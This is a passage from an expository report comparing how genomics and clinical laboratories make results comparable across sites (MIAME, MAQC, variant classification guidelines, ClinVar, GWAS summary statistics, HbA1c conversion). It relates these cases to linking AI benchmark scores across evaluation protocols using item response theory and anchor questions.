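The drugs must also have no effect on the negative controls, because calibration would treat a real effect as error. The original LEGEND study of blood-pressure drugs accepted a control only if the medical literature, side-effect reports and product labels all contained no evidence of a link. *Objective study validity diagnostics* (2025) later assembled 11,716 negative-control comparisons from the same study, but relied on labels alone and acknowledged that the original controls were more certain.

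Even perfect controls detect only errors that also affect the real question. Doctors may prescribe stomach-acid drugs for early signs of bleeding but not for early signs of an ingrown nail, so an ingrown nail control would miss this bias in a study of bleeding. Calibration also can't restore detail lost in mapping, and it shouldn't remove real differences between populations, such as a drug doing more harm to older patients.

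AI laboratories could run a similar check on their harnesses using a dummy model that gives every word the same probability. It should score about 25% on a four-option test, which is chance. Under the rule that adds up log probabilities for complete options, the shortest option would always win, and a score far from 25% would expose this bias. But the check would not reveal a token limit that cuts off a capable model halfway through its working, because the dummy writes no working.

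## Genomics laboratories and their shared standards

Databases of health records describe different patients, so when two databases disagree, researchers cannot be sure how much of the disagreement comes from differences in record-keeping. Genomics laboratories can often remove that doubt by analysing the same dataset, sample or piece of DNA. They have tried four remedies for mismatched results, and researchers have tested each one.

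| Remedy | What the laboratories share | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting standard | A list of what every study must disclose | Can outsiders repeat published analyses? |
| Common material | Identical samples | Do laboratories get the same measurements? |
| Common decision rules | Criteria for sorting findings into categories | Do laboratories choose the same category? |
| Common repository | Their conclusions, side by side | Do laboratories resolve the conflicts they discover? |

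### A list of what to disclose

A gene is active, or "expressed", when a cell copies it into RNA. A microarray is a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. It is covered in tiny spots of DNA, each of which binds material from one gene. The laboratory adds fluorescent dye to its sample, washes it over the chip and measures how brightly each spot glows. In one common design, the laboratory dyes one sample red and another green and washes both over the same chip. The ratio of red to green at each spot shows which sample has higher activity for that gene.

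Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001) explain in *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)* why microarray results were so hard to compare. The measurements had no objective unit, such as copies of RNA per cell. Most gave only the change relative to a reference sample, and laboratories rarely used the same reference. The factor for converting one laboratory's units into another's was usually unknown and could vary with how active the gene was.

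Their proposal, MIAME, lists the information that every published study should disclose, in six parts:

- the design of the experiment as a whole
- the array, including what is on each spot
- the samples and how the laboratory prepared and labelled them
- the procedure for applying the samples to the array
- the measurements, including the images and the numbers taken from them
- the controls used in normalisation, which adjusts different arrays so that they are comparable.

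MIAME specifies content but not a file format, and it does not prescribe equipment or methods of analysis. Brazma and colleagues thought it unrealistic to impose these while the technology was changing so fast. They described MIAME as an informal guide for "cooperative data providers" and did not try to close every loophole.

Suppose a spot has a red signal of 300 and a green signal of 250, and the chip itself glows at 200 in both colours. A laboratory that subtracts this background gets a ratio of 100/50, or 2. A laboratory that doesn't gets 300/250, or 1.2. If both publish a list of genes whose activity at least doubled, only the first list includes this gene. Raising the background estimate from 200 to 225 would change the first laboratory's ratio to 75/25, or 3, but would hardly affect a spot with signals of 20,000 and 10,000. Yet laboratories commonly published the ratios without the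 signal or background levels, so readers couldn't tell a weak spot from a strong one.

The society behind MIAME then persuaded journals to adopt it. According to the review article *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*, the Nature journals did so in 2002 and required authors to deposit their data in a public repository before submitting a paper. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that the journal *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would require MIAME for most microarray papers but would be "less strict" about depositing the data. Brazma (2009) reports in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* that most scientific journals required MIAME by 2009.

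*Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues, 2009) tested whether outsiders could repeat the analyses in 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each article. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies, but could not reproduce the other ten.

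The analysts failed mainly because the data were unavailable. When they had data but got somewhat different results, the usual causes were incomplete annotation and incomplete descriptions of the processing and analysis. Without annotation, an analyst may be unable to tell whether a column of numbers came from a patient or a healthy volunteer. Without a description of the processing, the analyst has to guess at choices such as whether to subtract the background.

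*Nature Genetics* is one of the Nature journals, so these articles appeared about three years after deposit became mandatory. The rule evidently did not ensure usable datasets. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest stricter enforcement and want authors to publish an explicit record of their analytical protocols, in addition to meeting the MIAME criteria. A validation program like the one for Every Eval Ever could detect a missing file, but someone would still have to judge whether a description of the analysis was complete enough to follow.

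The study has no comparison with articles published before MIAME, so it does not show whether the standard helped. Its sample was also small, and all the articles came from one journal. Ten failures out of 18 is 56%, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 75%.

### The same sample in many laboratories

Two perfectly documented studies may still disagree because their laboratories measure differently. In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began the MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC) project to find out how much results varied between laboratories. *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences* reports that more than 130 scientists from 51 organisations took part in the first phase, using seven types of microarray, or platforms.

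The sites measured the same four samples, which the project made from two reference RNAs. Mixing the references let the project check the sites' accuracy as well as their agreement. If a gene's activity is 100 in one reference and 200 in the other, a mixture of three parts of the first to one part of the second should give 125, so sites that all reported 150 would be wrong even though they agreed.

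*Performance comparison of two microarray platforms to assess differential gene expression* summarises the results as relatively low variation within and between sites, and high agreement between platforms on the thousands of genes whose activity differed between the two references. *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* describes a smaller comparison that gives a rough idea of how closely measurements can agree. When two laboratories used the same platform, their measurements of relative activity had correlations of 0.79, 0.89 or 0.93, depending on the platform. Correlations between platforms ranged from 0.63 to 0.92, excluding two platforms that agreed less well. Results also agreed better when the analysts matched spots by DNA sequence rather than by gene identifier, so part of the apparent disagreement came from faulty mapping.

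High correlations can hide large errors, however. Chen, Hsueh and colleagues (2007), in *Reproducibility of microarray data*, call MAQC's analysis of comparability "inadequate" and discuss problems with using correlation to measure it. One such problem is that correlation depends on how widely the genes vary. If two laboratories make independent errors of the same average size, the correlation between their results is

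r = V_gene / (V_gene + V_error)

where V_gene is the variance between genes and V_error is the variance of each laboratory's errors. Suppose that, on a scale where one unit means a doubling, V_gene is 9 and V_error is 0.56. The correlation is then 0.94, which looks excellent. But the difference between the laboratories' values for a single gene has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.56), or 1.06 units, which is slightly more than a factor of two. Correlation also ignores any constant gap, so it would be just as high if one laboratory's values were all twice the other's. In the same way, two AI test protocols could correlate highly across a mixture of very weak and very strong models but disagree about which of the two best models is better.

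The choice of laboratories also affects how well results agree. In a study where ten laboratories measured identical RNA using three platforms, relative measurements agreed well among the best-performing laboratories, but the laboratory could affect the result more than the platform. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* warns that favourable conclusions about microarrays relied on comparisons of the best laboratories or on small sets of top-ranked genes. MAQC also tested only technical variation. Its sites received RNA, not tissue, so comparing their results could not reveal errors in collecting and preserving tissue from patients.

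Common material remains useful after the original study ends. *The FDA's Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* notes that MAQC's data are public and that companies sell some of the samples. A new laboratory can therefore measure the same material and compare its results with the published ones. An open AI model can serve the same purpose because anyone can keep an unchanged copy. The AI institutes used one this way in their first joint test. A model behind an online interface is less suitable because its developer can change or withdraw it.

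### The same rules for judging a variant

Genetic testing laboratories must both detect and interpret *variants*, the places where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence. Most variants are harmless, but some cause disease, and a doctor may offer surgery or test relatives based on a laboratory's interpretation.

In 2015 the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued guidelines with five categories for genetic variants: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certain. To choose a category, a laboratory decides which of 28 criteria a variant meets. Each criterion has a strength, such as "strong" or "moderate", and the guidelines list the combinations that lead to each category. If the evidence is too weak or conflicting, the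 variant remains uncertain.

Amendola, Jarvik and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories*, tested whether laboratories using these guidelines classified variants the same way. Nine laboratories classified 99 variants with both their own methods and the guidelines. All nine assessed nine of the variants, and three laboratories assessed each of the other 90.

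| Agreement between laboratories | Own methods | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same category | 34% | 34% |
| Krippendorff's alpha (95% interval) | 0.77 (0.73–0.80) | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) |

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha adjusts for chance. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was lower with the guidelines, but Amendola and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant. The laboratories then discussed their disagreements by email and telephone, which raised full agreement to 70 of the 99 variants (71%).

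The figure of 34% sounds worse than it is because it counts only the variants that every laboratory placed in the same one of five categories. If each of three laboratories independently has a 70% chance of choosing the usual category, all three will choose it only 34% of the time (0.7³). Many of the disagreements were also about confidence. *Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar* (Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues, 2017) counts 43 disagreements among the 99 variants, or 57% agreement, when "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" are treated as one category and "benign" and "likely benign" as another. After the discussions, only five variants had differences likely to affect a patient's care.

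The variants may have been unusually hard as well. Caleshu and Ashley (2016), in *Taming the genome*, note that it is unclear how the laboratories selected them, and suggest that the 17% disagreement rate found for nearly 13,000 variants in a public database may be more typical. Harrison and colleagues add that most of the 99 were outside the range of variants and genes that the laboratories saw in routine testing. However, the difficulty of the variants does not explain why the guidelines failed to help, because the laboratories applied both methods to the same variants.

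One explanation is that the criteria contain terms that laboratories can interpret differently. Amendola and colleagues suggest clarifications for many of them, including these:

| Criterion | What it leaves open | Suggested clarification |
|---|---|---|
| A "well established" functional study shows damage | How well validated the study must be | Give less weight to less well-validated studies |
| The variant is too common to cause the disorder | Which disorder, and how people inherit it | Define both first |
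| Healthy adults have the variant | Whether anyone checked that they were healthy | Remember that population studies may not have screened people for the disorder |
| In this gene, truncated proteins "primarily" cause the disease | What "primarily" means | More than 90% |

Another criterion requires computer programs that predict a variant's effect to agree. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms* (Ghosh, Oak and Plon, 2017) notes that the guidelines do not specify which programs to use or how many. If each program independently has a 90% chance of being right, three programs will all be right 73% of the time, but ten only 35%. A laboratory that uses more programs will therefore meet the criterion less often for the same variants.

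Laboratories also changed the strength of the criteria, as the guidelines allow. A correction to *Performance of ACMG-AMP Variant-Interpretation Guidelines among Nine Laboratories* (2016) mentions three cases in which a laboratory gave less weight to functional studies. Such a change can alter a variant's category. For example, one strong and one moderate criterion make a variant likely pathogenic. If a laboratory downgrades the strong criterion to moderate, the variant becomes uncertain because two moderate criteria are not enough.

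Some disagreements were mistakes in applying the rules, and others arose because laboratories knew different things about a gene or disease. The common vocabulary hid all these differences. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* describes a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used the five categories, but only 36% used the criteria exactly as written. A doctor who reads "likely pathogenic" in two reports cannot assume that the laboratories followed the same steps.

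More specific rules and training may help laboratories agree. Caleshu and Ashley report that experts adapted the guidelines to MYH7, a gene involved in heart disease, mostly by removing criteria that did not apply and making others more precise. Early tests showed high agreement. *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis* describes a trial in which 53 Chinese laboratories received five sets of patients' DNA data. The laboratories misapplied many criteria but became more consistent after training. Some of the improvement could be because the second round used different cases, which may have been easier.

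Discussion can also produce agreement on the wrong answer. The nine-laboratory study had no independent record of which variants cause disease, so the rise from 34% to 71% measures agreement, not accuracy. Caleshu and Ashley similarly say the whole field should aim for classifications that are correct as well as consistent.

### A public record of disagreements

ClinVar, a free database run by the US National Institutes of Health, collects laboratories' interpretations of genetic variants. Landrum, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Human genome meeting 2016*, explain that each variant's page has a summary and a separate section with every submitter's interpretation. Doctors and laboratories can therefore see when two laboratories disagree, and the laboratories can then discuss it.

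Harrison and colleagues studied four laboratories that used ClinVar to find and resolve conflicts between their variant classifications. In January 2016 there were 6,169 variants that at least two of the laboratories had classified.

| Comparison of verdicts | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 3,845 | 62.3% |
| Different confidence only, such as pathogenic and likely pathogenic | 1,600 | 25.9% |
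| Uncertain against benign or likely benign | 508 | 8.2% |
| Pathogenic or likely pathogenic against anything else | 216 | 3.5% |

The last two rows cover the 724 conflicts. Agreement was highest for variants that almost certainly disable a gene (97.0%) and lower for missense variants (84.6%), which change one building block of a protein and may or may not do harm.

The laboratories reassessed 242 of the conflicts and resolved 211 of them, or 87.2%, which raised overall agreement from 88.3% to 91.7%. They might not resolve the other 482 conflicts at the same rate, because they did not pick the 242 at random. They gave priority to the conflicts most likely to affect patients, and resolved 79.3% of these, compared with 94.4% of the others they reassessed.

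For 100 resolved conflicts, Harrison and colleagues recorded why the laboratories had disagreed:

- In 36 cases, a laboratory had used outdated criteria, and reassessing the variant with current ones settled the matter.
- In 33 cases, a laboratory had evidence that the other lacked, such as whether relatives with the disease also carried the variant.
- In 17 cases, the laboratories already agreed but had not updated ClinVar.
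- In 14 cases, they had used or weighed public data differently.

More than half of these conflicts therefore came from old verdicts, which a laboratory could have updated without seeing another laboratory's evidence. Harrison and colleagues recommend starting with such updates because the full process took each laboratory an estimated one to two hours per variant. With two laboratories per variant, 242 variants would take roughly 480 to 970 hours in total.

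Laboratories often reached agreement by withdrawing a confident claim. Of the 92 resolved conflicts in which one laboratory had called a variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic, 68 ended as "uncertain", 23 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and one as likely benign. Reclassifying a variant as uncertain protects patients from treatment based on weak evidence, but it leaves many without an answer.

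The laboratories could not resolve the other 31 conflicts even though they had the same evidence and guidelines. Most of these disagreements were about how to interpret functional studies or how common the variant was. In eight of the 24 most medically important ones, the laboratories differed in their use of a criterion that accepts a "reputable source" having called the variant pathogenic as evidence. This criterion is risky in a shared database because, if one laboratory bases its verdict partly on another's, a reader may mistake the two matching entries for independent support. Amendola and colleagues recommend using it only when the underlying evidence is unavailable.

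Clinical laboratories submit to ClinVar voluntarily, and by 2018 they supplied more than 85% of submissions (Rehm, 2018, *Rapid communication of efforts to resolve differences or update variant interpretations*). They participate because no laboratory can investigate every rare variant alone, and a conflict in ClinVar alerts them that another laboratory may have different evidence. Much of that evidence comes from patients who have not consented to its publication, so the laboratories exchange the details directly. AI evaluators could similarly release their conclusions from tests that are too dangerous to publish, and compare the evidence privately when those conclusions conflict.

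The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a programme funded by the National Institutes of Health, also encourages laboratories to submit their data. It organises expert panels and helps laboratories resolve conflicts. ClinVar shows the level of review with stars. A variant can move from one star to two when all its submitters agree, and an expert panel's verdict receives three stars and overrides those with fewer. The journal *Cold Spring Harbor Molecular Case Studies* created a type of article for resolved conflicts, so that laboratories could publish the evidence and get credit for it. Neither Rehm nor Harrison and colleagues measured how much any of these incentives increased submissions.

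A repository can reveal a conflict only if at least two laboratories classify the same variant. Of the 49,734 variants submitted by the four laboratories in Harrison and colleagues' study, 88% were each submitted by only one of the four. *Assessment of Interlaboratory Variation in the Interpretation of Genomic Test Results* found that 72.3% of the 22,676 variants in a database of epilepsy genes had a single submitter. The number of conflicts rose over five years, possibly because more laboratories were testing the same variants, so a growing count does not necessarily mean that laboratories are getting worse.

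ClinVar's entries may also lack the reasons for a classification. In a study of two breast cancer genes, *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*, only two of the laboratories included their supporting evidence. Readers could use the other laboratories' entries to spot a conflict, but not to decide which laboratory was right.

### A format for results instead of raw data

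A genome-wide association study (GWAS) looks for statistical links between a trait, such as height or diabetes, and variants across the genome. Researchers usually share *summary statistics*, a table with one row per variant, because they do not reveal individual participants' data. The tables used to come in many formats, which *MungeSumstats* attributes to differences in traits, analysis software and research groups' preferences.

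The GWAS Catalog, a public collection of genome-wide association studies, introduced the GWAS-SSF standard in April 2023. The paper *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* lists the standard's eight mandatory fields.

| Mandatory field | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Chromosome and base-pair location (two fields) | To find the variant |
| Effect allele and other allele (two fields) | To know which version the effect refers to |
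| Effect size | To know the direction and strength of the association |
| Standard error | To judge precision and combine studies |
| Effect allele frequency | To check that the alleles are the right way round |
| p-value | To judge how surprising the result would be if there were no association |

The allele fields prevent a particularly damaging mistake. Suppose that people have either A or G at some position. One laboratory reports that each copy of A raises a trait by 0.10 units, and another reports that each copy of G lowers it by 0.10. These are the same finding. To combine two studies, analysts typically calculate a weighted average of their effects β, using the standard errors s:

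β = (β₁/s₁² + β₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

If the files do not name the effect allele, an analyst who averages effects of 0.10 and −0.10 with equal standard errors gets zero and misses a real association. If the files do name it, the analyst reverses the sign of one effect and gets an average of 0.10.

Naming the allele is not always enough, because DNA has two strands. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and C pairs with G. If one laboratory reports the alleles as A and G, a laboratory that reads the opposite strand will report them as T and C. An analyst can spot and correct this because the letters differ. But if the alleles are A and T, the opposite strand gives T and A, which are the same two letters. Both laboratories may then write "effect allele: A" and refer to different alleles.

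Allele frequencies can often be used to tell whether two laboratories read the same DNA strand. If A has a frequency of 20% in one file and 80% in another, and the populations are similar, the laboratories probably read different strands. Frequencies close to 50% in both files don't help. A variant's location can also be ambiguous, because its number depends on which edition of the human reference genome the laboratory used.

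Several fields contain overlapping information, so a program can also check them against each other. For example, an effect of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02 is five standard errors from zero, so its p-value should be about 0.0000006. The program can flag a row whose p-value is very different from the expected one. AI evaluation records rarely permit such a check, because many contain a score but neither its standard error nor the number of questions.

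The eight fields do not describe the trait. Two tables can both be valid even if one study identified people with depression from doctors' diagnoses and the other used a questionnaire. GWAS-SSF therefore requires a standard set of accompanying information, but analysts still have to decide whether the two definitions are close enough for their purpose.

Monthly submissions to the Catalog rose by 33% after the standard was published. The Catalog's staff take this as evidence that researchers accept the format and can use it, though growth in the field or pressure from journals and funders could also have contributed. The increase still suggests that the eight mandatory fields did not deter many contributors.

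*The variant call format provides efficient and robust storage* describes GWAS-VCF, a rival format to GWAS-SSF. Results for more than 10,000 studies are available in GWAS-VCF, which adapts VCF, a general file format for DNA variants. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international body that develops standards for sharing genomic data, maintains VCF and publishes new versions as needs change. Researchers who combine studies from both formats need a conversion program, but converting is fairly simple when each file identifies the variant, the effect allele and the uncertainty.

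## Statistical conversion between tests and protocols

When two methods give different numbers for the same property, an analyst has to estimate how the numbers relate. Medicine has a successful example in haemoglobin A1c, a blood test for diabetes. The test measures how much of a person's haemoglobin has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous weeks. US laboratories report the result as a percentage. Some other countries use millimoles per mole, the unit of a reference method from the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC). NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*, from the US programme that certifies these tests, gives the conversion:

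percent = 0.09148 × mmol/mol + 2.152

A result of 53 mmol/mol is therefore 7.0% on the US scale. Changing the units alone would give 5.3%, because 10 mmol/mol equals 1%. The other 1.7 points come from a difference between the methods, which by the same equation shrinks from 1.9 points at a US reading of 5% to 1.2 points at 12%. Japan and Sweden had their own methods and need their own equations, which convert 53 mmol/mol to 6.6% and 6.1% respectively. An analyst therefore can't convert a percentage without knowing which method produced it.

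Shared samples made these equations possible. Laboratories in the IFCC's network calibrate their equipment with mixtures of purified haemoglobin A1c and haemoglobin A0, according to NGSP. The relation between the methods must also stay stable, so the networks keep monitoring it. A shared sample must behave like patients' blood under every method, a property called commutability. *Investigating the Factors Affecting the Commutability of Hemoglobin A1C Frozen Pooled Blood* notes that a sample may contain substances that interfere with the measurement, which can make results inaccurate.

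NGSP also gives an equation for estimating a person's average blood sugar, in mg/dL, from the A1c percentage:

average glucose = 28.7 × A1c − 46.7

The equation for predicting average glucose from A1c converts an A1c of 7.0% to 154 mg/dL. It comes from a study of 507 people, in which A1c explained 84% of the variation in average glucose. Because the result is a prediction, it can be wrong for an individual even if both measurements are perfect. Estimating a programming score from an MMLU score is more like this prediction, while converting between two MMLU protocols is more like converting between two methods of measuring A1c.

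### Ability and difficulty

Exam boards have a similar problem when this year's exam is harder than last year's. Weber (2025) describes *test equating* as a class of methods for making different tests comparable when it isn't feasible to give them to identical groups. Many of these methods use item response theory, which separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For an AI model, the usual formula is

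P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. If θ equals b, the chance is 50%. If θ is one unit higher than b, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. The Rasch model gives every question the same discrimination, so the chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) applies the Rasch model to language models.

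The formula can also be written as

log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the *log-odds* of a correct answer. It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.94 at 95%. Going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step on this scale than going from 50% to 55%, which fits the idea that the last few questions are the hardest.

### One shared model

Suppose that two laboratories use different protocols and have tested only one model in common:

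| Laboratory | Model | Score | Log-odds | Lead over shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shared | 70% | 0.85 | |
| A | X | 80% | 1.39 | 0.54 |
| B | Shared | 60% | 0.41 | |
| B | Y | 75% | 1.10 | 0.69 |

Model Y ranks above Model X because it leads the shared model by more. X has the higher raw score, but Y was tested at Laboratory B, whose test seems harder because the shared model did worse on it. Adding Y's lead to the shared model's log-odds at Laboratory A gives 1.54, so Y's expected score there is about 82%.

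This conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that both tests have the same discrimination. If B's test had a discrimination of 1.5 and A's had 1, Y's lead in ability would be 0.69/1.5, or 0.46, and X would rank higher. The ranking reverses once B's discrimination is about 29% higher than A's. Checking for such a difference requires at least two shared models of different ability, because the gap between them would be wider on the test with higher discrimination.

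The other assumption is that changing the protocol shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. Differences in elicitation easily violate this assumption. Suppose that Laboratory B spent a week tuning its prompts for Y but gave the shared model a standard prompt. If Y would have scored 69% without the tuning, its lead over the shared model under equal treatment is only 0.39 log-odds, and X should rank higher. Even if tuning raised Y's score only from just under 72% to 75%, it would put X and Y in the wrong order, and readers could not detect the error from either laboratory's scores.

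Sampling error also matters more than in a direct comparison, because the calculation uses four scores. The standard error of a log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)) for a score p on n questions. With 200 questions per test and independent errors, the standard error of the difference between the two leads is 0.32, about twice the difference of 0.15. Each laboratory would need about 3,400 questions for the difference to reach two standard errors.

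### Testing the method on real scores

Hugging Face scored the same models on MMLU with different programs, so its results can be used to check such a conversion. LLaMA 30B scored 58.4% with the original code and 45.7% with EleutherAI's harness, a difference of 0.51 in log-odds. An analyst who knew only this difference could predict other models' scores with the original code by adding 0.51 to the log-odds of their harness scores.

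| Model | EleutherAI harness | Predicted score, original code | Actual score, original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 48.8 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Falcon 40B | 52.7 | 65.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 33.3 | 45.4 | 26.2 |

The prediction is good for LLaMA 65B, which comes from the same family as the shared model, but nine points too high for Falcon and 19 points too high for GPT-NeoX. The GPT-NeoX error arises partly because that model was close to guessing, and the formula assumes that a weak enough model would score 0% rather than 25%. The harness also raised GPT-NeoX's score and lowered the others', so no single shift could be right for all of them, and LLaMA 30B is not what blood-testing laboratories would call a commutable sample for these models.

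More shared models would give a better estimate of the average shift but would not make the individual shifts more alike. The shifts for the four models are 0.61, 0.51, 0.12 and −0.34. Reporting only the average, 0.23, would hide that the conversion is unreliable for any one model.

Conversion errors can be even larger for agents. An analyst who used Claude Opus 4.1's scores to link the two scaffolds compared on CORE-Bench Hard in Batzner et al. would predict a score of 83% for Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but it actually scored 42.2%.

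### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. They chose to work with average scores because answers to individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. Their formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with updated data and a rescaled set of numbers.

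Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The fitted formula can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks on which the two were tested.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of a unit is also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 1.60 and slope 1, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 74%.

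The formula fits fairly well for something so simple. It explained an average of 71% of the variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. The estimated capabilities also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate). This relation is about as close as the one between A1c and average glucose.

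A single capability number leaves out models' strengths and weaknesses in particular areas, so some of its predictions fail. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of essentially the same data that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strong programming with weaker vision and maths. A user who chooses a programming assistant by the capability number alone could pick the wrong model.

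A more basic problem for comparing laboratories is that the formula has no term for the laboratory or the protocol. Epoch ran some of the tests itself with consistent settings, but it collected other scores from outside sources, which generally used different scaffolds for different models. If a developer gets a high score with a better scaffold, the fit will attribute some of the gain to the model. An analyst could treat one benchmark under two protocols as two benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, but only if enough models had been tested under both protocols.

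The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count roughly twice, although the answers would be the same. The difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate because most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

### Using individual questions

Analysts can estimate each question's difficulty from instance-level data. Batzner and colleagues did this for three datasets in the Every Eval Ever repository, using the version of the formula in which every question has the same discrimination.

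| Dataset | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 69 |
| JudgeBench (judging answers) | 350 | 55 |
| Wordle Arena (word puzzles) | 63 | 46 |

The researchers found that Wordle Arena's questions were generally harder and varied more in difficulty, and they suggest that GPQA may soon become too easy to separate the best models. But they fitted a separate statistical model to each dataset. Within each fit, only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the predictions, so a difficulty of 1 on one dataset need not equal a difficulty of 1 on another. Wordle Arena's questions might look harder partly because weaker models took the test. A common schema made the three analyses easier to run, but it did not put their results on one scale.

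*Growing Pains*, by Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, links datasets by keeping the estimated properties of some questions fixed. The method estimates the properties of questions in a first dataset from the answers of reference models, then selects representative questions as *anchors*. When a new dataset arrives, the method estimates its questions' properties but leaves the anchors' values unchanged. Re-estimating everything would shift the scale each time, so models' old ability scores would no longer be comparable with new ones. The method also describes ability by several numbers instead of one, which allows for models with different strengths.

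The method was tested on 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, with each subject treated as a dataset. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predicted scores were off by an average of two to three percentage points. The next table shows the Spearman correlation between the predicted and full rankings, and compares this with averaging a random sample of the same number of questions.

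| Suite | Questions per dataset | Random sample | Fixed anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MMLU subjects | 10 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| MMLU subjects | 25 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| MMLU subjects | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| MMLU subjects | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The anchors helped most when there were few questions. On the MMLU subjects, random samples of 25 or more questions ranked the models just as well. Using 100 questions per dataset covers 0.7% of MMLU in the suite that counts MMLU as one dataset, but roughly 40% in the suite that counts each subject as its own dataset.

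An error of two to three points is small enough for a rough comparison but larger than the 1.6-point gap that remained between the UK and US scores on GSM8K. The Open LLM Leaderboard ran all its models itself, so the error for that suite doesn't include differences between laboratories' protocols. The method became reliable on that suite only with about 100 reference models, though 25 were enough for the MMLU subjects.

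Anchors must also keep the same difficulty. *From Displacement to Stability* (Coniam, Lee and Lampropoulou, 2025) describes an English test in which 76 of the 489 reading questions served as anchors, and the analysts limited how far an anchor's estimated difficulty could move from its assigned value. AI evaluators have a particular reason to make the same check, because anchor questions may leak into the training data of new models. The questions would then be easier for those models, and a method that holds the old difficulties fixed would overestimate their ability.

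Another problem is that future models may be better than all the reference models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps only anchor questions that at least one reference model answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time. A much stronger model may answer nearly all of them correctly, which would show that its ability is high without measuring it precisely. The paper proposes generating harder questions and linking them to the existing scale.

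### How uncertain is the score?

A conversion is only as good as the scores that go into it, so analysts need to know how uncertain those scores are. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) points out that this uncertainty depends on whether the score is meant to measure *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, or *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all similar questions.

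Suppose that a model always gets the same 80 out of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy, meaning its accuracy on those questions, is exactly 80% every time a laboratory runs the test. Another 100 questions of the same kind might give 76% or 84%, so its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on all questions of that kind, has a standard error of about four points. The usual formula gives a standard error of four points for both measures, which is right for generalized accuracy but makes benchmark accuracy look much less certain than it is. Laboratories need benchmark accuracy to check whether they can reproduce each other's scores on the same questions, but they usually need generalized accuracy to say which model is better at science. According to NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

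Keller and colleagues recommend considering *generalized linear mixed models*. A simple one looks like the Rasch model:

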